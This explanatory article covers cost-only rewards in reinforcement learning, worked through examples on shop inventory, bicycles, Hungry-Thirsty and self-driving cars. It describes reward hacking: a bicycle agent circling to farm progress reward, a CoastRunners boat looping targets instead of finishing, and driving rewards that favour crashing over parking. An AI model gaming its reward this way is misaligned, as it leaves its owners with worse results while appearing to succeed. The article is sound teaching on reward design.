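# Cost-only reward functions in reinforcement learning

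## What is a cost-only reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The surroundings then move to a new state and the cycle repeats. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to try actions whose results it does not yet know (exploration) and use the rewards to learn which were worth taking. A cost-only reward penalizes the agent for the real losses and expenses that its actions cause, and gives it no bonus for acting as experts think it should.

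*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), opens with the example of a robot learning to return a table tennis ball. The state consists of the position and speed of the ball and of the robot's joints. The actions are the torques at the motors, and the policy determines which torques to apply in each state. The reward could depend on whether the hits succeed and on secondary matters such as energy consumption.

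A single reward is a poor guide to a policy, because an action can have its main effect much later. Learning algorithms therefore try to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Most textbooks also discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 18 ten steps from now counts as about 6.3 today. Kober and colleagues point out that designers have to tune the discount factor by hand, and that a low value produces short-sighted policies, which can be unstable in robot control.

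### Costs and rewards differ by a minus sign

Control engineers mostly write about minimising cost, AI researchers about maximising reward. The translation is simple enough that *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives it as a glossary: the reward of a stage is the opposite of the cost of a stage, and maximising the value function is minimising the cost function. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) has the same fact as an equation, which comes to this:

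$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right] = -J(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $c_t$ is the cost the agent incurs at step $t$, $r_t = -c_t$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. $J$ is the expected discounted cost and $V$ is the expected return. Negating every cost negates the expected discounted sum, so $V = -J$, and ranking policies from lowest to highest cost gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest return. For example, a policy with an expected discounted cost of 120 has an expected return of −120, so it ranks above one with an expected return of −400.

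The argument holds with or without discounting. A proposition in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) covers any measure that is linear in the step-by-step costs, including total cost, discounted cost, long-run average cost and their expected values. The paper nonetheless calls the two models only "almost" equivalent, and it criticizes how people who think in terms of reward tend to invent rewards that "motivate" a robot to act in ways they have already chosen. It does not object to rewards as concrete as a business's profit.

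The word "cost" in "cost-only" means that the number records something that really happened to somebody's money, time or equipment, rather than agreement with an opinion about how to act. The number can be positive or negative.

### A shop that orders stock every day

Take a shop that decides each morning how much of a product to have on the shelf. If it holds $x$ units and customers ask for $d$, the day's cost is

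$$c = b \cdot \max(d - x,\, 0) + h \cdot \max(x - d,\, 0)$$

or $b$ times the unmet demand plus $h$ times the leftover stock. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, an account of reinforcement learning for stock control at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, describe this as the standard loss in inventory theory. Let $b$ be 9 and $h$ be 1, the same nine-to-one ratio that they used in their experiments on synthetic data. On a day with demand for 12 units, a stock of 10 leaves two customers without the product and costs 18. A stock of 15 leaves three units over and costs 3. The cost-only rewards for those two choices are −18 and −3. (In a real business $b$ and $h$ are hard to put numbers on; suppose that the shop has them right.)

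Running out is so much worse than overstocking that the shop should hold more than it expects to sell. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 16 units, deliveries arrive overnight, and unsold units don't spoil. Stocking 12 units, the average demand, costs 4, 0 or 36 depending on the day, or 13.3 on average. Stocking 16 costs 8, 4 or 0, an average of 4. An agent whose reward is $-c$ can discover this by trying different stock levels and comparing their costs.

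Now bring in an experienced buyer whose rule is to keep 12 on the shelf, because that is what the shop sells on a typical day. The designer hopes to speed up learning and subtracts a penalty of $k$ for each unit by which the stock strays from 12:

$$r = -c + H, \qquad H = -k\,|x - 12|$$

$H$ is a heuristic reward, a term that rewards behaviour that experts believe leads to good results. The expected figures over a 30-day month, without discounting, are as follows.

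| Stock each morning | Real cost to the shop | Return, costs only | Return with k = 1 | Return with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 400 | −400 | −400 | −400 |
| 14 | 260 | −260 | −320 | −440 |
| 16 | 120 | −120 | −240 | −480 |

With $k = 1$ the best policy is still to hold 16, although its lead over the buyer's rule has shrunk from 280 to 160. With $k = 3$ the order reverses, so an agent that learns perfectly holds 12 every morning and costs the shop 400 a month instead of 120. The agent has correctly maximised its reward, but that reward now largely measures agreement with the buyer.

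The switch happens when $k$ passes about 2.33, the amount the shop saves per day for each extra unit between 12 and 16. A designer who knew that figure could choose a safe penalty, but would already know that the buyer's rule was wrong. If the buyer had been right and the rule had been to hold 16, the same penalty would have steered the agent towards the cheapest level and done no harm.

The shop example separates three quantities that discussions of reward often conflate. The objective, $J$, is what the owner wants, here a low real cost, and the owner will judge the finished policy by it. The training reward, $r$, is what the agent receives at each step while it learns. The heuristic reward, $H$, is whatever the designer has added to $r$ based on expert opinion. A cost-only design has no $H$. The phrase "earned a higher reward" is ambiguous because a higher return doesn't always mean a better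 $J$. In the last column of the table, the policy with the highest return has the worst $J$.

Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) also note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that a reward in principle only has to specify the task, but in practice designers often add hints about how to do it. Xie and colleagues cite two examples from stock control. De Moor and colleagues (2022) changed the reward so that the policy learned from existing ordering rules, and Maggiar and colleagues (2025) penalised a policy for violating properties that theorists had proved optimal policies to have. A proof is better support for a penalty than a buyer's habit, but it is a good guide only to the extent that its assumptions match the actual business.

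Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, recommend that the designer first write a reward that expresses the task faithfully, and only then add knowledge that makes training easier. For the second step they propose potential-based shaping, which adds terms that leave the optimal policy unchanged under stated conditions. The penalty in the shop is not a potential-based shaping term.

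A training reward that leaves out $H$ may still not match the objective exactly. Alibaba judges its policies partly by turnover time, which is average leftover stock divided by average sales. A ratio of two averages can't be split into daily portions, so the company trains on an approximation. It computes the ratio over the days between the arrival of one order and the arrival of the next, and assigns the result to the first order. Discounting creates a similar mismatch if the owner cares as much about next month's money as about today's. Neither mismatch comes from adding advice about how much to order, so the reward can still be cost-only in the sense that matters here.

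### Which charges are real costs?

As a rough test, a negative term in the reward is a cost if somebody would bear the loss even if no one were training an agent. The penalty for straying from 12 fails this test. It enters the sum with a minus sign, just as the cost of leftover stock does, but no one is poorer by $3k$ because the shop held 15.

In robotics, some penalties are real costs, some are not, and some are hard to classify. Kober and colleagues mention that hitting a table tennis ball very hard may score well but is likely to damage the robot or shorten its life, and a penalty for that wear is a real cost. They also mention penalties on rapid changes of action, which designers add because simplified models of the robot represent such movements badly. These penalties mainly keep the robot to movements the model represents well. If the rapid changes also wear out the gears, part of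 the penalty is a real cost, and the designer would have to say how much.

Their survey also describes Crusher, an outdoor robot whose planning software assigned a "cost" to every cell of a fine grid. The designer cared about time and risk, which the grid could not represent directly. Careful work on the mapping from terrain features to costs produced driving that seemed to take both into account. The figures were useful and were called costs, but they came from engineering judgement rather than from actual expenses such as repair bills.

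Positive rewards can also pass the test. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when it completes its task and 0 when it fails. Changing these rewards to 0 for success and −1 for failure lowers the total for every attempt by exactly 1, so without discounting, the two schemes rank all policies the same way. A reward for the final result is part of the objective and doesn't specify how to reach it.

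### Cost-only does not mean sparse

A reward is sparse if it is informative at few steps and dense if it is informative at most of them. Whether a reward uses expert hints is separate from how often it is informative, and all four combinations occur. People may assume that a reward without expert hints must be sparse because the familiar examples are games in which the only signal without such hints is a win or a loss at the end.

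| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| **Real costs only** | Daily stock costs | The bill for a rare breakdown |
| **With a heuristic** | Payment for getting closer to a goal | One-off bonus for a subgoal |

The shop's reward is dense because the loss builds up day by day. Xie and colleagues note that this provides a signal for each action during training. The signal can still be delayed, because when deliveries take several days, an order has no effect on the shelf until it arrives. In their synthetic experiments, they therefore attributed to each order the losses from its arrival until the next order arrived.

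An agent that schedules maintenance for a machine that fails about once in two years has a sparse cost. If we ignore the price of the maintenance itself, the reward is zero on some 700 days and then hugely negative on one. Each of these rewards is accurate, but almost none of them helps the agent learn. If it tries two schedules for a month each and the machine survives both, the returns are identical. Kober and colleagues explain that the learner has to observe variance in the reward to improve, because it cannot determine which policy is better if the return is always the same.

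The usual dense heuristic is distance to a goal. For example, a delivery robot might receive a small reward for every metre it moves closer to the address, even though the customer gains nothing until the parcel arrives. By contrast, a penalty for distance travelled reflects a real cost if the operator pays for energy by the metre. A sparse heuristic gives a single bonus for an intermediate action, such as calling the lift in the customer's building. The robot receives this bonus at most once per trip and learns nothing from it on other steps, but the bonus is still a form of expert advice, and the advice is bad if the stairs are quicker.

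Designers give up a simple reward because it can make the task hard to learn. Kober and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the complexity of the reward and that of the learning problem, so making the problem easier requires a more elaborate reward. Their example is ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which a player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. The most natural reward has two values, depending on whether the ball is in the cup. To make the problem tractable, they needed a less intuitive reward that used the distance between the ball and the cup together with information about direction.

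Dai and Walter note that accurate rewards are often easy to specify in sparse form but are then hard to learn from, while dense rewards give more feedback but are harder to specify accurately, and the errors show up in the trained behaviour. The shop avoids most of this trade-off because its real costs are already dense, so the designer does not have to invent an extra signal. Learning can still be difficult, and Xie and colleagues report that standard methods for stock control were highly sensitive to their training settings. The trade-off is far harsher for the maintenance agent, or for a table tennis robot rewarded only for winning a match. Kober and colleagues warn that such a robot may receive the reward so rarely that it is unlikely ever to succeed within its working life.

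## Why keep expert heuristics out of the reward?

The usual advice is that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give this rule in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), the field's standard textbook, with chess as their example. The agent should be rewarded only for winning. If the designer also rewards it for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board, it might find a way to take pieces even if that means losing the game.

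For example, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the designer adds 0.1 for each point of captured material, on the usual scale where a pawn counts 1 and a queen 9. An agent that captures 30 points and then loses receives 3 − 1 = 2, while one that wins quickly after capturing 6 points receives only 1.6. Each side starts with 39 points, so if the designer cuts the bonus to 0.02 per point, every win is worth more than every loss. This reduces the problem, but the agent maximises its average reward over many games, so it will still give up some wins for enough extra material. Ten extra points of captures per game are now worth 0.2, the same as turning a loss into a win in one game out of ten.

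Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence has nearly the same rule, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) shorten to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them" in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. Researchers often break it. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and judged that 13 rewarded behaviour as well as results, and that another two arguably did. The designers' choice is understandable, because much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, and an agent rewarded only at the end has trouble working out which of its many actions helped.

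There are three separate objections to these payments. A designer can deal with one of them and still be caught by another.

### The agent may collect the payment and neglect the goal

The best-known example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal.

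A reinforcement learning agent learned to balance a bicycle without any advice about how to ride. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that the agent learned only from a penalty for falling over. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, the agents needed about 500 attempts before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

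Reaching a goal was harder, because the agent had to balance and steer towards it at the same time. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

To see why circling paid, suppose the agent earns one point for every metre by which it gets closer to the goal, and the goal lies outside the circle. On one half of the loop, the distance to the goal falls from its highest value to its lowest. The difference between the two is the diameter of the circle, however far away the goal is. On the other half the distance rises again, at no charge. A loop of radius $R$ therefore earns

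$$2R \text{ points for } 2\pi R \text{ metres of riding, or } \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32 \text{ points per metre}$$

Suppose an agent riding towards a goal earns one point for each metre it gets closer and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle that doesn't enclose the goal earns points equal to the circle's diameter in metres on every loop. At a radius of 30 metres, that is 60 points a loop, so without discounting the circling agent overtakes the direct ride on its 17th loop and can keep going. A 500-point bonus for arrival only delays this to the 26th loop.

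Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent gained reward for moving towards the goal but lost none for moving away, so it could collect reward by riding in circles. If it had also lost a point for every metre it moved away, each loop would have earned exactly zero. Potential-based shaping generalises this fix. Randløv and Alstrøm also noticed that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, so circling could also keep the agent upright.

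OpenAI saw much the same behaviour when it trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent looped through three of the targets and never finished the race. The game's designers had presumably placed the targets to draw players along the route. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented the circling. That is plausible here, since anyone who watched the boat for a minute would have seen the mistake.

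### The expert's way may not be the best way

A heuristic can also do harm that nobody notices. The agent reaches the goal and behaves as the expert recommended, so the designer never learns that a better policy existed. In the shop, an agent that held 12 units every morning would have looked well trained, even though holding 16 was much cheaper.

Randløv describes a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro had been developing since 1991. It learned from more than a million games against itself and was close to expert strength by 1995. It played one opening position differently from the experts, and people who analysed both choices using probability theory found that the program's was better. If Tesauro had given the program a large enough reward for opening as experts did, it would have learned the weaker play.

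One opening position doesn't show that experts are usually wrong, and a designer whose expert is right loses nothing by following the advice. But the designer often can't tell in advance whether the expert is right. Randløv argues that the trainer doesn't need to know the correct action in a given situation, only which situations are good and which to avoid. An agent trained this way can in principle solve problems that no human knows how to solve. She also acknowledges that such meagre feedback is partly why learning is slow.

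Knox and colleagues warn that extra reward terms can make an agent learn faster while lowering the best performance it can reach. A designer who compares two learning curves after a short run will then miss the harm and choose the worse reward. The researchers recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting the return under both it and the modified reward, so that nobody mistakes more expert-approved behaviour for better performance.

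Their survey also suggests that expert heuristics can be unreliable. One of the 13 publications rewarded the car for passing other vehicles, and another rewarded it for not changing lanes. Each reward may have suited its own simulated road, but on an ordinary motorway a driver generally has to change lanes to pass, so at least one of them would encourage the wrong behaviour there.

### Each added term sets an exchange rate

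The size of each term in a reward determines how much the agent will give up on the other terms to improve it. Suppose a self-driving car loses 100 points for a collision and, because good drivers keep to the middle of the lane, 0.5 points per second for every metre it strays from the centre. If it moves over by an extra metre for six seconds to pass a cyclist, it loses 3 points. If the extra metre lowers the chance of a collision by 2 percentage points, it reduces the expected collision penalty by only 2 points. The agent therefore learns to stay in the middle of the lane and accept the extra risk to the cyclist.

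The designer chose 0.5 because it seemed small next to 100. That choice set how much risk the agent would take for a tidy lane position, though no one had decided that the position was worth that risk. The mistake is the size of the reward. Keeping to the centre is sound advice on most roads, and unlike the bicycle agent, this one isn't exploiting a loophole.

Real costs also have to be weighed against each other, which can be difficult, but fuel and repair bills are already in money, and the owner can check the amounts. Being half a metre from the centre of a lane has no such bill, so there is nothing to check the 0.5 against.

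Knox and colleagues list many things that a driving reward might have to combine, including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. They had found no research on measuring how well such a combination matches the interests of the people affected. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a person's preferences between sets of possible runs with the preferences the reward implies. In the cyclist example, if a person prefers the runs in which the car moves over but the reward ranks them lower, the measure would count this as a disagreement.

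The measure can reveal a bad exchange rate, but someone still has to state their preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* cautions that if those stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes, the result may be unreliable and mislead the designer.

### Tuning the reward by trial and error

In practice, designers often settle the exchange rates by trial and error. In an earlier version of the driving survey, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), eight research teams described how they designed their rewards. All eight wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

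In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of designing rewards by trial and error. Experts face a trade-off between accurate but sparse rewards and dense ones that are easier to learn from. They typically choose a dense reward, which they find by experimenting.

The test problem was Hungry-Thirsty, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had introduced in 2009. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes hungry again straight afterwards. Thirst returns at random after a drink. The objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Thirst doesn't count towards the objective, so the agent has to drink only because it can't eat otherwise.

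Booth and colleagues first confirmed in computer experiments that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings the designer fixes before training, such as the discount factor). An overfitted reward works well with the algorithm the designer tuned it on and worse with others. They then observed reinforcement learning experts designing rewards under controlled conditions that imitated their normal work, and again found overfitting.

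A designer trains an agent on one reward, looks at the result, changes the reward and trains again. This process selects rewards that suit the particular learning algorithm, including its weaknesses. If the algorithm explores too little, for instance, the designer may end up adding a large bonus to compensate. An algorithm that explores well doesn't need the bonus and may learn the wrong behavior because of it.

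Booth and colleagues also found that the experts typically judged each state-action pair separately, by how good it was compared with the others. A learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, so a reward built from sensible individual judgements can still specify the wrong task.

A simplified version of Hungry-Thirsty shows both problems. The food is five moves from the water, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it isn't hungry, 0 if it is both hungry and thirsty, and $x$ if it is hungry but not thirsty. One routine is to stay at the water and drink on every step, so the agent receives $x$ per step but never eats. The other is to drink, walk to the food, eat until it is thirsty and return to the water, turning back early if it gets thirsty on the way.

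The second routine feeds the agent on about 39% of steps. The agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty on $0.9^5$, or 59%, of its trips and then eats 10 times on average, which makes about 5.9 meals per trip. A trip averages about 15.1 steps: 10 until thirst returns, 4.1 to walk back and 1 to drink. Dividing 5.9 by 15.1 gives 0.39. The average reward per step over a long run without discounting is as follows.

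| Reward for being hungry but not thirsty (x) | Staying at the water | Drinking, then going to eat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

With the values in the last row, an agent that maximises total reward will stay at the water forever and never eat. The values still look reasonable one at a time, since being fed is best at 1, being hungry but not thirsty is second at 0.8, and being both hungry and thirsty is worst at 0. Staying at the water earns more than eating once $x$ passes about 0.57, and a designer who only compares one state with another has no reason to suspect this.

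The break-even value of $x$ also depends on the discount factor, because the walk to the food delays the meals. For an agent that starts just after a drink, it is about 0.51 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.32 at $\gamma = 0.7$. A designer who tuned the reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ could choose $x = 0.4$ and get an agent that eats regularly, but the same reward at $\gamma = 0.7$ would produce an agent that never leaves the water. With $x = 0$, going to eat is the better routine at any discount factor above zero, although the agent may take a long time to discover it.

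### A limited learner may do better with a different reward

That long wait is the basis of the strongest reply to the textbook rule. Barto, who co-wrote the rule, also helped develop the reply. Singh, Lewis and Barto argued in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) that the reward that produces the best results can differ from the objective. A real learner has limited time, memory and computing power, so it may do better on the objective by training on a different reward.

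They treat the choice of reward as an optimisation problem of its own, known as the optimal reward problem. Let $L(r)$ be the behaviour that a particular learner produces when it trains on reward $r$, and let $J$ be the expected real cost of that behaviour. From a set of candidate rewards $\mathcal{R}$, the designer chooses

$$r^* = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(L(r))$$

In Hungry-Thirsty, $J$ can be the number of steps on which the agent is hungry. Singh, Lewis and Barto counted over the agent's whole lifetime, so slow learning counted against it even if the final policy was good. The cost-only reward is −1 for every hungry step and 0 otherwise. If this reward is one of the candidates, $r^*$ can't do worse on $J$ and may do better.

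If the learner could always find the policy that maximises its reward, and lost nothing while learning, no other reward could do better than the cost-only one. Adding expert heuristics to the reward can therefore help only by making up for the learner's limits.

In the simplified version, where only hunger affects the reward, an agent that has just started learning wanders onto the water and drinks, and its reward doesn't change. To find out that the drink was useful, it has to reach the food and eat before it gets thirsty again. It would succeed 59% of the time if it walked straight there, but it doesn't know where to go. If it wanders for 40 steps first, the chance that it still isn't thirsty is $0.9^{40}$, about 1.5%, so most of its early drinks appear useless.

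Even after one successful meal, a learner that passes credit back one step at a time hasn't yet learned that drinking is worthwhile. It first learns that eating is good when it isn't thirsty, then that the square next to the food is good, then the one before that, and so on back to the water.

A small reward for not being thirsty shortens this process. With $x = 0.1$, the agent receives a reward after its first drink and soon learns to return to the water when it is thirsty. It then spends more time able to eat, so it is more likely to eat successfully when it reaches the food while exploring. The reward for eating is ten times the reward for not being thirsty, and the table shows that the full trip is still the better routine. However, the agent must leave the water often enough to find the food.

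Singh, Lewis and Barto chose the rewards by search rather than by this kind of reasoning. They trained agents on many combinations of rewards for hunger and thirst and compared how often the agents were fed. The most successful rewards treated thirsty and non-thirsty states differently, even though the objective didn't include thirst.

Sutton and Barto accept this exception in their textbook and compare it to evolution. Animals can't directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. This liking works well enough in environments similar to the one where it evolved, but it can be harmful elsewhere. A reward chosen for one learner in one environment has the same weakness.

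The reply therefore weakens the rule, but the reasons for it remain. It shows that a cost-only reward isn't always the best one to train on, a serious concern for anyone with a limited budget, but not that an expert's guess at a better reward will be an improvement. The best reward also depends on the learner, as Booth and colleagues found when experts tuned rewards by hand. Someone who solves the optimal reward problem therefore repeats the search whenever the learner changes.

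That search can take a lot of computation. Hungry-Thirsty has four combinations of hunger and thirst, so if each can take one of nine reward values, there are 6,561 candidate reward functions, and the designer has to train at least one agent to test each. The designer also needs a reliable count of how often the trained agents were hungry to choose between them, so the plain objective is necessary even if no agent trains on it.

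## Who decides what the costs are?

People have to make judgements to write a cost-only reward, even though the reward contains no advice about how to act. Somebody chooses which losses to count, how much each one matters relative to the others, and how long to keep counting. The shop example assumed costs of 9 for a missed sale and 1 for a leftover unit.

### Pricing an empty shelf

Alibaba stocks more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, and it trains its agent without $b$ and $h$. Xie and colleagues explain that both costs are hard to quantify, particularly because the company can't observe unmet demand. Once a product runs out, sales records don't show how many more customers wanted it.

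The company therefore uses two measures it can observe. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with no stock left. Turnover time is roughly how long a unit sits in the warehouse. The training reward is a weighted mix of the two. In one set of tests, cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point was worth about as much as cutting turnover time by two days.

This substitution can change which policy is best. The measures below are for the shop, where demand is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 16 units.

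| Stock each morning | Days ending with an empty shelf | Turnover time (days) | Real cost per day (b = 9, h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 0.13 | 13.3 |
| 14 | 33% | 0.24 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 33% | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 17 | 0% | 0.42 | 5.0 |

A stock of 16 satisfies every customer, but on a day with demand for 16 the shelf is empty at closing time, and Alibaba's formula counts that as a stockout. At the company's exchange rate, the best choice is then 17, which costs the shop 5 a day instead of 4. A stock of 14 also scores better than 16 on these measures, although it costs more than twice as much. Stocking an extra unit is a minor drawback of using measures that the owner can actually take, but somebody's choice of how to count stockouts has changed the shop's best policy.

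The reward still looks cost-only by the test used earlier. A shop with an empty shelf loses sales, and idle stock ties up money, whether or not anyone is training an agent. Neither term rewards the agent for ordering as an experienced buyer would.

The weights in the reward depend on managers' judgment. At Alibaba, managers set targets for availability and turnover, and the system automatically converts these into weights. Xie and colleagues mention that availability matters more for bestsellers and turnover for slow-selling products. The managers' targets determine how heavily the reward penalizes stockouts, but the managers leave order quantities to the agent.

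The training data depend on another estimate. The agent learns from past demand, and for days when a product sold out, Alibaba extrapolates demand from the time it ran out. If a shop open for 12 hours sells all 12 of its units in the first 9, a simple extrapolation gives a demand of 16 units. This estimate will be too low if most customers come in the evening.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

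Costs are harder to set for self-driving cars than for stock, because they include injuries, delays and frightened passengers. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for rewards and applied them to the 19 publications in their survey. They studied ten of these closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. Failing any of the first five checks means the reward has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

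| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for behaviour as well as results | 13 of 19, arguably 15 |
| Preference order | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays despite an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained agents exploit the reward | No disasters, one milder case |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits something that matters | 10 of 10 |
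| Redundant attributes | Two terms charge for the same loss | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

To check the preference order each reward implied, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both undiscounted returns for only nine of the ten rewards, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

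One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. A car that crashes after 500 metres gets about 501 points, including a few for gaining speed, while a parked car gets 0. Another of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

All seven also gave bonuses for behaviour that the designers thought would lead to good driving. The two reward functions that ranked the parked car higher gave no such bonuses. Two is a small sample, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that bonuses for things like speed accumulate before the crash and can outweigh the penalty for it. In one of the seven, the car earned 625 points for speed over half a trip and lost 10 for the collision.

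### How many crashes does a reward tolerate?

The two better rewards still penalized crashes far too lightly. One of them, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, is about as close to cost-only as a driving reward gets. A car crossing a junction loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points if it collides, and gains 1 point for reaching the other side.

Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that doesn't move runs out of time after 20. The three possible returns are then:

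- **Staying put:** 100 steps at −0.01, or −1
- **Crossing safely:** 20 steps at −0.01, plus 1, or 0.8
- **Crashing halfway:** 10 steps at −0.01, minus 10, or −10.1

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. Driving and staying put have the same expected return when

$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1 - p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

At this rate the car makes about 5.06 safe crossings per crash. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, and the car covers half of that distance when it crashes, so it travels

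$$(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02 \approx 0.11 \text{ km per crash}$$

A car that crashed every 120 metres would earn more by driving than by staying parked.

Under the other reward, for driving through crowds, driving and not driving score equally at about 1 km per crash. This was the strictest of the nine rewards, yet an agent would still score higher by driving even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

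Their estimate for those drivers is therefore roughly 2,000 km per crash, or 100,000 junction crossings. With a crash penalty of $C$, the junction reward breaks even at $(C - 0.9)/1.8$ safe crossings per crash, so $C$ would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 for the break-even point to match even those drivers' crash rate. The comparison is rough, since junctions are more dangerous per kilometre than open road and several of the inputs are guesses, but such errors seem unlikely to account for a factor of 18,000.

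Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An agent crashes often early in training, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the correct penalty in the objective, then training with a smaller one and raising it to its full value as the agent's driving improves.

Designers still commonly set penalties by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that projects using CARLA had a wide variety of reward terms, including a small bonus for every moment without a collision. In *CRAFT* (2026), one part of the reward subtracts 5 for a collision and 2 for running a red light, so two collisions reduce it as much as running five red lights.

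*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalizes hitting a pedestrian or cyclist by 15 points and hitting another vehicle by 10. Leaving the road also subtracts 15, and a successful trip adds 25. If these were the only terms and a parked car scored 0, a car that hit a pedestrian on five of every eight trips and completed the other three would score the same as the parked car. This shows that a list of penalties can be hard to judge until someone works out what behavior it would permit. It doesn't show that the trained car was dangerous, because the full reward has other terms and designers of safe reinforcement learning often limit risk by other means too.

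### Measuring progress and setting a time limit

Even when designers agree that something matters, they may disagree about how to measure it. Knox and colleagues considered scoring a car's progress as the fraction of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much rather have the second car for their own commutes, because a passenger whose trip is cancelled before it starts is still at home.

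The result also depends on how long costs accumulate. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at junctions where the car's view was blocked. A car that stays put then loses 3 points instead of 1, so crossing becomes more attractive. If a safe crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even point falls from about 110 metres per crash to about 47. The break-even crash rate therefore more than doubles, even though the crash penalty is still 10.

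Too short a period can hide a cost altogether. *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* (2025) considers a battery that stores electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. If the owner counts only the day's income, the best plan is to charge and discharge as hard as the equipment allows, which shortens the battery's life. The paper therefore also considers revenue over the battery's whole lifetime. Its method is mathematical optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, but an agent rewarded for daily income would have the same incentive. (Discounting can also make a distant loss look small.)

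### A cost left off the list is free

If a loss doesn't affect an agent's reward, directly or indirectly, the agent will accept any amount of it for a tiny gain in reward. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car that earns points for progress and loses none for an uncomfortable ride may learn to accelerate and brake violently. They closely studied ten reward functions and judged that each left out at least one of eight things that matter in driving, such as fuel, wear or the passenger's experience.

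In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), an agent decides how long each green light at a junction should last. It is rewarded for vehicles that get through and penalized for queues and waiting time.

If the designers left out only the waiting-time penalty, the queue penalty would still account for much of the waiting, because waiting vehicles form queues. If they left out both, the agent would be rewarded only for getting vehicles through. It could give a quiet side street very little green time and lose almost no reward, however long the few drivers there had to wait.

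The reward at least counts those drivers when they finally cross, but it often leaves out pedestrians entirely. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on using reinforcement learning to coordinate traffic lights at several junctions. Only two included pedestrians in the reward.

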